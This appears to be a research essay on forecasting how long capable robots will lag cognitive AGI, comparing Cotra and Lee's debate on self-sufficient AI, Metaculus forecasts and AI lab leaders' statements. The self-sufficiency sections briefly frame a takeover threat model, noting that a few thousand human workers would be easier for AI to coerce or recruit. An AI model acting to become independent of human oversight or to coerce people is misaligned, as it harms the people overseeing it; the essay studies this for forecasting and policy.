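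Cotra proposed the milestone because people were arguing over whether AGI had already arrived, and she thought the term had become too vague to forecast. According to Coinlive, Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin had earlier suggested a similar definition of AGI, as AI that could carry on civilisation alone if all humans vanished and it had robot bodies to use. Cotra's milestone instead requires the robots to exist already and to be working in the right places. She considers this an advantage because she expects AI firms and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

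### What the machines would have to do

Repairs would keep the machines running, but they would not let the AI grow. Cotra thinks it might start growing by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. When those gains ran out, it would have to build more chips, data centres and power stations. Over many doublings it would also run short of materials and have to find substitutes, cope with heat and pollution from its industry, and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She concludes that it would need to discover new science.

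Growth is a demanding test because equipment wears out. Suppose chips last five years on average, and people and machines together make enough each year to equal 60% of the existing stock. If the people disappeared and output fell by 90%, new chips would amount to 6% of the stock a year, while 20% wore out. The machines would still be making chips unaided, but the stock would shrink. For the stock to grow, output without people would have to stay above a third of its old level. Better software could hide the shrinkage for a while by running more AI copies on fewer chips.

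In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later applied her levels of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, meaning the whole chain of industries that make and power AI. Self-sufficiency is somewhat harder than production adequacy and much easier than production supremacy. It is harder than adequacy because, without people, the machines have to produce replacements faster than equipment wears out.

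### Two forecasts that count from 2026

In her January post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten, by the first quarter of 2036. Timothy Lee later debated her in the magazine *Asterisk* (Cotra and Lee). He found it hard to give a number, but put the chance within 20 years at under 10%, his median at 50 years, and the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. His median would be somewhat earlier if he assumed that self-sufficiency will arrive eventually, because a 20% chance of "never" leaves 80 percentage points, 50 of which fall before 2076.

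Both forecasts start from 2026 rather than from AGI, so the lag they imply depends on when cognitive AGI arrives. The table shows that lag for two assumed arrival dates.

| Forecast of self-sufficient AI | Date | Lag if cognitive AGI arrives in 2030 | Lag if cognitive AGI arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: more likely than not by | Early 2036 | At most 6 years | At most 1 year |
| Lee: under 10% likely by | 2046 | 16 years | 11 years |
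| Lee: median | 2076 | 46 years | 41 years |

The 2035 column doesn't represent Cotra's view well. She didn't assume any date for AGI, and if AGI didn't arrive until 2035, she would probably expect self-sufficiency after 2036. Lee's date depends less on AGI, because he thinks the main obstacles are physical. Cotra recalled a tweet in which he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His median date would then be about 40 years after AI gained those abilities.

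Cotra also estimated the lag directly in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025. She expected AI to outperform the best human expert at every remote task, probably in the early 2030s. She thought such AI might then need "maybe a year, maybe a couple years" to control enough machinery to run and repair the chip factories and gather the raw materials, though she was very unsure how hard this would be. Her starting point is more advanced than cognitive AGI, so the lag from cognitive AGI would be longer by the time AI needed to overtake the best experts.

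Cotra's odds for the fastest scenarios imply an even shorter delay. In January 2026, she gave a 5% chance to expert-beating AI by the end of the year and 2.5% to self-sufficient AI. She thought the main route to self-sufficiency was for AI at about the expert-beating level to work out quickly how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoids then made each year, or with other existing machinery. If nearly all of the 2.5% came through that route, her odds imply about an even chance that self-sufficiency would follow expert-beating AI within the same calendar year. Such small probabilities are rough, and they apply only to scenarios in which AI improves explosively. Even working at human speed for 20 hours a day, 10,000 humanoids would do the work of only 35,000 people on 40-hour weeks, so this route depends on AI finding a far less laborious way to run mines, power stations and chip plants.

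A few weeks later, Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Faster progress in software makes the lag start earlier, but shortens it only if it also speeds up physical work.

Cotra's delay of a year or two is hard to reconcile with estimates of robot production. Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand, and Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. A delay as short as hers requires superhuman AI to speed up the factories or, as she expects, earlier AI to have already automated much of industry. In a footnote to the January post, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI firms face little regulation, like new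 technology and can take over work from slow suppliers. This is convincing for AI laboratories and chip designers, but less so for mines and power grids, whose owners are older firms with less to gain from AI.

### How many people the machines would still need

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from a dispute over whether poor control or poor hardware holds robots back. Cotra thinks the problem is control, while Lee suspects that the human body may have advantages that motors and steel can't match. Aeroplanes surpass birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Living tissue also repairs itself, which nothing made by ordinary manufacturing can do. If the last few tasks need such a body, making more of today's robots won't be enough.

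Spare parts could make up for some of this, since robots working without people could replace worn fingers, which can't heal. Lee says that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could cope with robots that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. With tens of millions, he says, the repairs would become a huge industry.

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people do unskilled physical work while AI directs them through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks AI could in principle run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots as well, with people doing only the leftover tasks, but he still rejected a figure in the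 thousands. He argued that robots might do 99% of a job in mining, logging or running fibre-optic cable through crawl spaces, but a person has to be on site for the other 1%, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies something the AI needs.

The two estimates may be for economies of different sizes. Thousands of people among millions of robots is about one person per thousand machines. If tens of millions of people do 1% of the work, the whole economy needs the labour of billions, roughly as much as today's world economy. An economy that only had to build more of itself, like the one Binder describes, would need far less labour.

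Lee's point about distance holds even in a small economy, because the number of people needed depends on how many places need somebody as well as on how much work is left. If 200,000 mines, substations and factories each needed one person nearby, they would need 200,000 people, even if each person worked an hour a week. Travelling crews would reduce the number, but breakdowns would last longer. An AI planning for independence could also concentrate its industry in fewer places, but it would have to build those sites before it could do without the old ones.

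### Whether AI could learn what chip workers know

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have learned by doing and haven't written down. Lee thinks the chip industry may depend on it so heavily that AI would struggle to run the plants. He imagines that everyone in the industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan each have specific knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

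Cotra's first answer is that firms will already have trained AI on this work by reinforcement learning, which is learning through trial and reward, because automating it is profitable. Her second is that future AI will be much better at unfamiliar tasks, so it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects the AI that emerges from automated AI research to learn new skills, including those for mining and semiconductor manufacturing, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.

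Damon Binder replies that remote jobs, like physical trades, require tacit knowledge, so an AI that can do all remote jobs must already be good at acquiring it. Many copies might learn in parallel, and a developer could then copy the result as often as needed. He also doubts that text and video lack as much know-how as the objection assumes, but he leaves that argument for another time.

AI's ability to copy skills is a strong answer to part of Lee's worry. Chip firms find it hard to expand abroad partly because each expert can work in only one place, whereas an AI that had mastered one plant could help run all of them. But an AI would first have to master one plant, which requires access to the machines, the fault records and preferably the workers. Lee's thought experiment removes the workers before any AI has learned from them, which is unlikely if AI spends years working alongside them.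 Learning could still be slow, because if a wrong setting shows up only in finished chips, each trial takes as long as making a chip, however fast the AI thinks.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that profit would push firms to automate chip plants. Lee questioned how large the profit would be. A plant would save several thousand salaries, but it might not run much faster without its staff, and he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that the shortage is of expertise rather than manual labor. If so, AI with that expertise would be extremely valuable, which supports Cotra's view that firms will try hard to train it.

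Collier's harder question was about the thousands of minor suppliers further up the chain, whose owners have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these jobs. She compares this to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. Her forecast depends heavily on these robots, because without them somebody would have to automate each supplier separately.

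Chip plants take a long time to build, even with all the knowledge in place. A reader of the first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, doubted that massive spending could make up for chipmaking's complexity and long lead times. The reader conceded, however, that chips might not become the bottleneck until after the economy's fourth doubling. Output would by then be 16 times its starting level, so the bottleneck would slow an AI economy that was already growing well, and might not prevent self-sufficiency.

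### Routes that skip conventional robots

AI might also become self-sufficient through tiny, partly biological machines. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in the laboratory research needed to develop them. In her January post, she suggested that AI might one day run inside something like bacteria, which could replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would not need a global supply chain, so AI could become self-sufficient without robots that match human dexterity or cost as little as a bricklayer.

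A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion proposed a version that uses insects such as fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. The reader suggested breeding a huge mass of them and then merging them, by something like a caterpillar's metamorphosis, into large living robots that would build ordinary factories and mines. At one doubling every three days, a kilogram would become a million tonnes in about 90 days. But the crops needed to feed the flies grow much more slowly. The proposal also requires control over animal development far beyond what biologists can do now.

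Lee thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find some such technology eventually, but that it might take decades. Experiments on today's AI can't settle how fast systems far more intelligent than the best people would make such discoveries. Cotra thinks a very low probability for this route is hard to justify, but she doesn't give a number. She attributes her ten-year forecast to the simultaneous automation of software and physical work and to large gains in general intelligence. Slow progress in humanoids would therefore weaken her forecast without ruling it out.

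### Weaker milestones and what would change each mind

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone, and expects weaker versions to be more useful for policy. Her main proposal is to track how many people AI needs. She guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and wants to know when that number will fall to a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000, partly because a few thousand people would be far easier to coerce or recruit in a takeover. It also matters how skilled those people must be, because an AI that needs 10,000 experienced chip engineers is in a weaker position than one that needs 10,000 people who can follow instructions through an earpiece.

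To find the current number, Cotra suggests that researchers map the whole chain of AI production, starting with TSMC and the power industry, and record what people and machines do at each stage. If her forecast is right, machines should take over more of those tasks in the next few years. She would also like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make. If general-purpose robot control stagnates over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer, but the gains general language models made in 2026 are evidence against that.

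Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities and especially their cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre machines, would be a sign that he was wrong. Counterpoint's forecast implies roughly threefold growth in 2026, which looks like such a rise, but few of these robots replace workers yet, and manufacturers publish almost nothing about repairs.

Some evidence could push Cotra and Lee in opposite directions. Suppose that over the next few years fixed arms and driverless vehicles take over most tasks in the AI supply chain, while humanoids remain rare. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, because machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would take the shortage of humanoids as a sign that people were still essential for the last few percent of each job.

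## Reading a lag off two separate forecasts

Forecasters often publish separate dates for AGI and capable robots without estimating the lag between them. Readers then subtract one date from the other. If a crowd expects AGI in 2027 and a capable robot in 2030, the lag seems to be three years.

The best-known pair of dates comes from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one probability distribution per question. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), posted in January 2020, covers a purely cognitive system. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), posted that August, also requires a robot to do physical assembly. The median is the date by which the crowd gives the event a 50% chance. On 26 October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November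 2030 for general AI, with about 1,900, a gap of 3.2 years.

### What the two questions require

Weakly general AI is a single system that meets four requirements. It must pass a text-only Turing test of the kind once used in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest in which judges tried to tell the machine from a person. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. It must do as well as the top quarter of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. And it must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all its rooms within 100 hours of play.

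The conditions for general AI are harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, lists them in full. The Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges can send images and audio and are told to try to unmask the machine. The system must average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. It must also follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable actuators. One success is enough. A credible statement by the developer that its system meets all the conditions also settles the question, as does a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

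This gap starts and ends earlier than the robotics lag in its usual sense. It starts well before cognitive AGI because a system could meet all four conditions for weakly general AI without being able to do a bookkeeper's job. It ends too early because a robot that has built one model car has not shown that it can do most manual tasks, let alone cheaply or in large numbers. Starting early overstates the lag, while ending early understates it, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel.

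The questions also differ in more than the robot requirement. General AI arrives only when a system meets every condition. If weakly general AI arrives in 2027, a system can build the car in 2028, and no system fools determined judges for two hours until 2031, the gap between the two Metaculus dates would be four years, but robotics would account for only one of them. The two dates still set an upper limit on the lag. A system that meets every condition can build the car, so consistent forecasters can't expect car-building alone to come later than November 2030.

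Many forecasters may not be thinking about robots at all. The question's title doesn't mention them. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a saved copy of the Metaculus page from February 2026, lists eight factors that users thought could change the date, including a Chinese war with Taiwan, regulation, a loss of funding and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid. None of the eight concerns robots. If forecasters overlook the model car, the gap between the two forecasts mostly measures how much harder "general" sounds to them than "weakly general".

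### How the gap has changed

The medians have moved a good deal in less than two years.

| When people made the forecasts | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (weak), February 2025 (general) | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.3 |
| July 2025 (weak), August 2025 (general) | May 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
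| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters thought weakly general AI was two years away, and ten months later they still thought it was two years away. Over roughly the same period, the median date for general AI moved to more than three years after the April 2030 date that Metaculus showed in February 2025.

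The gap then shrank by about a year and a half between October 2025 and July 2026. More than half of that change came from a later forecast date for weakly general AI. A reader who saw only the gap might have attributed the whole change to growing optimism about robots.

Between July and October 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved about one year earlier, and the date for general AI moved about two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those months, which may explain much of the change, since general language models were also starting to control robot arms. But the release could also have made the Turing test or the programming problems look easier, and the medians can't separate these effects.

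Forecasters also put some probability on starting dates that had already passed. In October 2026, a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI fell before 23 September, a month before the forecast. Metaculus uses the date when someone first publicly describes a qualifying system, even if the ruling comes later, so some forecasters may believe that such a system already exists but nobody has confirmed it. Others may not have updated their forecasts. Either way, the gap partly depends on when someone runs the tests.

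### Why the difference between medians is not the median lag

Even with perfect definitions, subtracting the medians can give the wrong answer. Suppose that there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | AGI arrives | Robots arrive | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2043 | 15 |
| B | 2032 | 2035 | 3 |
| C | 2050 | 2052 | 2 |
| Median of the column | 2032 | 2043 | 3 |

The median dates are 11 years apart, but the median lag is 3 years. The median AGI date comes from future B and the median robot date from future A, so the 11-year gap doesn't occur in any of the three futures.

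The same two sets of dates also fit other lags. If robots came in 2035 in future A and in 2043 in future B, the lags would be 7, 11 and 2 years, with a median of 7. There are six ways to match the three robot dates to the three AGI dates, and the only one that gives a median lag of 11 has robots arriving 15 years before AGI in future C. Someone who sees only the two published distributions can't tell which matching the forecasters had in mind.

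Subtracting one median from the other can also understate the lag. If AGI came in 2028, 2032 or 2040 and robots in 2034, 2033 or 2046 respectively, the medians would be 2 years apart but the median lag would be 6 years. The same problem arises if the three pairs of dates are the views of three people instead of three possible futures.

Subtracting one forecast date from the other works if the lag is the same in every future. Metaculus forecasters don't seem to believe that. In October 2026 the middle half of their distribution for weakly general AI covered about three years, from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI it covered about eight and a half, from March 2028 to October 2036. A fixed lag would shift the distribution later without widening it. Unless the two groups hold different views, forecasters must be very unsure about the lag as well as about when weakly general AI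 will arrive.

Subtraction also works if general AI arrives earlier in futures where weakly general AI arrives earlier. The lag then grows as AGI comes later, from 1.5 years at the early ends of the two ranges to 3.2 at the medians and about 7 at the late ends. But anyone who expects a later AGI to shorten the lag can't also use the 3.2 years from the medians.

The difference between two mean dates always equals the mean lag, but the same isn't true of medians. In the three futures above, both are 6.7 years. However, a few very late dates can dominate a mean. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.4% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199 or not at all. That 1.4% alone pushes the mean back by more than two years. Manifold's expected date for general AI, which is a mean, is 2036, later than every Metaculus median in the table of forecasts. Different people bet on Manifold,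 so the choice of average explains only part of the difference.

A simulation avoids the problem altogether, because it can record both dates in every run, subtract them, and take the median of the results.

### Dates for robots alone

A question about robots alone avoids the unrelated conditions in the general AI question, but its answer depends heavily on the chosen task. Denain and Rivière announced a series of robotics questions with Metaculus when they published their production estimates in April 2026. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, the page of the user who posted the announcement, lists three dated building tasks. The table compares them with older questions on the page for Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which concerns a robot that can change a baby's nappy. The last column subtracts the median for weakly general AI in the same month.

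| Robot milestone | Date of forecast | Median | Forecasters | Years after weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a kindergartner at building with LEGO | October 2025 | March 2027 | 219 | −0.6 |
| Reliable general household robot | October 2025 | August 2032 | 53 | 4.8 |
| Change a baby's nappy safely, in a robot on sale to the public | October 2025 | July 2041 | 18 | 13.7 |
| Build IKEA furniture unaided | October 2026 | November 2029 | 32 | 2.2 |
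| Build a personal computer unaided | October 2026 | February 2030 | 23 | 2.4 |
| Build a small house unaided | October 2026 | August 2032 | 16 | 4.9 |

In October 2025 the method gave lags from minus seven months to nearly 14 years, depending on the task. The nappy question also requires a product safe enough to sell to parents, so its late date may reflect liability as much as dexterity. Building a small house is closer to general manual work than any other task in the table, but only 16 people forecast it.

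Forecasts from such small groups can shift quickly. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had 19 forecasters and a median of August 2030. By October, with four more forecasters, the median was six months earlier. Users listed factors such as the millimetre precision the job requires, which they thought would delay it, and standardised parts, which they thought would speed it up.

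Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave it a 74% chance. This forecast is more relevant to cost parity than the ones about building tasks, although price is only one part of a robot's hourly cost. On one question in the series, 21 forecasters gave a 60% chance that a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing would start before 2031. None of these forecasts is conditional on AGI, so they can't show whether forecasters expect cheap robots because of AGI or regardless of it.

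### Questions about the interval itself

Metaculus has a question that asks for an interval directly, but the interval ends at superintelligence. It asks, once weak AGI exists, "how many months will it be before the first superintelligent AI is created?" In October 2026, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. A year earlier, 332 forecasters gave a median of 32.8 months. No question on the October 2026 list asks for the time from AGI to a robot.

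Adding 28.1 months to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI, which must be able to build a model car. In October 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. This order would be strange, because a superintelligence with suitable arms should be able to follow the instructions for a model kit. It may be an artefact, since adding medians is no more reliable than subtracting them and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Or forecasters may expect AI to pass the formal test well after it gains the ability.

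A few of the site's questions are about the world five years after AGI. Twenty-eight forecasters expected 39.7% of the US population to have jobs then, compared with a little under 60% in recent years. This suggests they expect people to keep most jobs, perhaps because robots will still be scarce. But slow adoption of AI in offices could also keep people in work. If AGI in these questions means the system that can build the Ferrari, the five years begin after a capable robot arm exists.

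Bettors on RemNi's Manifold market *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* put the chance at 79%. RemNi also links there to a separate market on whether AGI will come before the millionth humanoid. The odds on that market would indicate which is likely to come first, but not by how much.

A better question would be how many months after a specific AI milestone a specific robot milestone will arrive, and it would have to allow negative answers. Unlike the pair of medians, separate answers for AGI in 2028, 2032 and 2040 would also show whether forecasters expect a later AGI to shorten the lag.

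## What the heads of AI laboratories have said about the lag

Heads of AI laboratories are seldom asked directly how long general-purpose robots will lag cognitive AGI, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came close to answering that question in February 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether robotics would be "quickly solved" once AI companies had a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's name for AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners. Amodei expected such AI to transform robotics, and said to "maybe tack on another year or two", according to the transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla, have given separate dates for AI and robots, so their lags have to be calculated from the difference.

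### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei measures the lag from a later point than cognitive AGI. Patel quoted Anthropic's description of the AI it expected by late 2026 or early 2027, which could use the interfaces people use for digital work, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners, and "interface with the physical world". Measured from cognitive AGI, the lag would also include the time AI takes to advance from that level to the one Anthropic described.

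He said the country of geniuses was one to three years away, which he called a 50/50 hunch, and gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten years. If the hunch is right and the change in robotics follows one or two years later, that change would come between February 2028 and February 2031.

It is less clear what he was adding the year or two to. Earlier in the interview he said that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the country of geniuses after one year, two, or possibly even five. He later said that robotics would earn trillions too, after the same "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast" spread through the economy, and then added the extra year or two. If he meant that robots come a year or two after the geniuses, the lag is one to two years. If he meant that robot revenue comes a year or two after other AI revenue, the lag is two to four years, or as many as seven.

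The two readings also put the end of the lag at different points. A single superb prototype might count as a revolution in robotics, but trillions of dollars in revenue would take a very large number of robots. At $30,000 each, one trillion dollars a year means selling 33 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought that making even 15 million humanoids a year would take unusual luck three years after a demand shock. Renting robots out, or selling arms and vehicles as well, would lower the 33 million figure. A delay of only a year or two would still require AI to speed up factory building a great deal, and Amodei said only that "we'll get better at building the physical hardware".

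His growth forecast doesn't suggest an industrial explosion either. He thinks AI may raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, which would double output in roughly four to seven years. Binder calculates a doubling time of about one year for a fully automated economy.

Amodei had already used the word "lag" at Davos in January 2026, but about office jobs, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He thought AI might be better than people at everything within one to two years, but he expected half of entry-level white-collar jobs to take one to five years to disappear because the labour market adapts. Fortune (2026) reported that he also warned that month that a hostile "country" of AI systems could build an army of robots, but the article doesn't say when this might happen.

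### Altman's three dates

Altman (2025) wrote in the June essay *The Gentle Singularity* that agents that do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots "that can do tasks in the real world" "may" arrive in 2027. He is less sure of each successive advance. These dates put the robots about two years after the agents and about one year after the systems that produce novel insights. Because he gives only calendar years, the first gap could be anywhere from one to three years, and the second from a few weeks to two years.

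Neither starting point is cognitive AGI, since the agents of 2025 could not do all remote work. By the end of that year, Altman wanted people to agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Hassabis in an interview (Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). If AGI had arrived by then, robots in 2027 would come at least a year after it. But Altman also called the term under-defined, so the date of his remark is a poor starting point.

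The robot milestone is even less precise. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called it "a bold prediction", with a reservation about the word "may". Waymo's taxis and Amazon's warehouse machines were already doing tasks in the real world when Altman wrote, so on a literal reading the milestone had already been met and there was no lag. If he meant robots that can do most manual tasks in unfamiliar places, 2027 looks early, given how often Figure's robot still failed at three household chores in late 2026.

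Altman's essay also describes a later stage, which he doesn't date. He supposes that people make the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way", and that those robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots. If output grew steadily from the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026 to the 510,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, the millionth humanoid would appear late in 2030. Even working at human speed for 20 hours a day, a million robots would do the work of only 3.5 million people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. AI could take over the office jobs among them, but a million robots would probably be too few for the rest.

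### Hassabis counts robots as part of AGI

Hassabis told Kantrowitz at Davos that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities people have, including inventing a new theory of physics as Einstein did. He also included physical intelligence, with elite athletes as his example. He thought robotics was "still way off" that standard, and he put AGI as a whole five to ten years away. Because his definition of AGI includes physical intelligence, the lag from AGI to a capable robot is zero or less.

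In the discussion with Amodei, the moderator recalled that Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Hassabis replied that he was on "the same kind of timeline". This estimate and the five to ten years he gave Kantrowitz refer to the same event, because he said in both conversations that he includes working robots in AGI. The difference of one to six years between them is therefore not an estimate of how long physical ability will lag behind cognitive ability.

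In an interview also recorded at Davos, Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis expected "breakthrough moments" in robotics over the next 18 months or so and said the field needed more research. He told Bloomberg he expected a breakthrough in 18 months to two years and put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, according to a third-party summary, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The breakthrough would then come between mid-2027 and January 2028, two to three years before AGI reaches a 50% chance. That makes the lag negative, but a breakthrough could fall far short of a robot that does most manual tasks.

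### Musk and AGI in a body

At Davos, Musk said that AI "smarter than any human" might exist by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026*. He also said that its economic potential lay more in humanoids than in software. On X, he predicted that Tesla would be one of the companies to develop AGI, and probably the first to build it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Robots Could One Day Reach AGI-Level Intelligence*. He did not estimate the lag between AGI in a data centre and AGI in a robot in that post.

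Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that by 2030 there would "probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons" than there are surgeons on Earth (Fortune, 2026). That is two to four years after the date he gave for AI smarter than any human. His prediction requires robots to be both highly skilled and numerous, and it contradicts Brooks's forecast about robot hands.

Stellar Moments also summarises an interview in which Musk said that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", and that robots would go from scarce to plentiful in about five years. AI that can do half of those jobs is still far short of cognitive AGI, so a lag measured from that point is longer than one measured from cognitive AGI.

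### The statements side by side

| Speaker and date | Starting event | Robot milestone | Lag in years | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Agents that do real cognitive work, 2025 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world, 2027 | 1 to 3 | "May" |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems with novel insights, 2026 | The same robots, 2027 | 0 to 2 | "Likely", "may" |
| Amodei, February 2026, first reading | Country of geniuses, 2027 to 2029 | A revolution in robotics | 1 to 2 | "Maybe" |
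| Amodei, February 2026, second reading | Country of geniuses, 2027 to 2029 | Trillions of dollars in robot revenue | 2 to 4, at a stretch 7 | "Maybe" |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI including physical ability, 50% by 2030 | Breakthrough in robotics, mid-2027 to January 2028 | −3 to −2 | More research needed |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, end of 2026 or 2027 | More great robot surgeons than human surgeons, by 2030 | 2 to 4 | "Might", "probably" |
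| Musk, interview in Stellar Moments | AI can do half of non-physical jobs, already true | Plentiful robots | About 5 | "Approximately" |

Most of the figures fall between zero and four years. They agree less than they appear to, because the starting events range from the agents of 2025 to AI smarter than any person. Nobody in the table gives a date for cost parity or self-sufficient AI.

### Reasons for expecting a short lag

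Amodei's first reason is that capable AI will be able to control robots. Patel had argued that people can learn to operate today's robots remotely, so an AI that learned as people do should solve robotics at once. Amodei thought the AI might not need to learn that way. Its developers could train it on many video games, simulated robots or computer screens until the skill carried over to real robots, or it could learn to control an unfamiliar robot from instructions and examples while using it. GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo seven months later are consistent with the first route, but it did not improve when shown an example, which is evidence against the second.

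His other reason is that AI will be much better than people at designing robots. Altman gives a related reason in his essay, that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, though he wasn't writing about robotics in particular. Neither man discusses physical testing, such as bending a robot's wires for months to see whether they last.

At Davos, Hassabis said that having "hardware in the loop" may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, though he could see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics. According to Stellar Moments, he named three obstacles in robotics: algorithms that need too much data, hands, and the difficulty of generating synthetic data for physical tasks. He said studying robots had given him "a newfound appreciation for the human hand". He hopes that models that generate realistic video will help, because a model that can predict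 how liquids and objects behave could let a robot simulate many possible movements before choosing one.

He also has an explanation for why cognitive skill came first. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that almost the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well AI could learn language from the internet "without having to act in the world". If language had required a body, mental and physical skill might have arrived closer together.

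Hassabis and Amodei disagree mainly about the order of events. Amodei expects Nobel-level AI to come first and to do much of the work of developing robots, which would follow soon afterwards. Hassabis thinks AGI needs an understanding of the physical world, so part of the robotics has to come earlier, while people still do most of the research. In 2026, general language models took the lead in robot control without a robotics breakthrough, which supports Amodei's view, but their trouble with precise fitting and with physical limits of reach supports Hassabis's caution.

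Only Amodei gives slow adoption as a reason for delay. He said large firms adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months later than start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to their staff. Patel called this kind of argument "cope". He said an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with every copy. If firms still hesitate, he argued, the AI probably can't do the job. Amodei's argument is stronger for robots, since someone must build, deliver and install each one, but he didn't mention this and treated the spread of robots much like the spread of software.

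### Commercial interests and changed dates

Musk has the most direct stake in robots, and has said that Optimus will eventually account for about 80% of Tesla's value (Fortune, 2025). His date for AGI has also slipped. Molla, in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, notes that about two years before Musk's post on X, he had predicted AGI within two years. If his AGI date keeps moving later while the date for robot surgeons stays at 2030, the lag he implies will shrink without robots arriving any sooner.

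Altman's forecasts also promote his company. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of his statements, including *The Gentle Singularity*, read more like "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. That is a reason to give little weight to his statement that robots "may" arrive in 2027, though it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

Hassabis objects to the use of AGI as "a marketing term", and he said at Stanford that he suspected some of the industry's messages had ulterior motives such as raising money. However, he has a professional interest in robots, since Google DeepMind is working with the robot maker Boston Dynamics, starting with car factories, and he spends some of his time on robotics. According to Stellar Moments, he became more convinced of the case for humanoids after studying the field for much of a year, because people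 designed the physical world around the human body.

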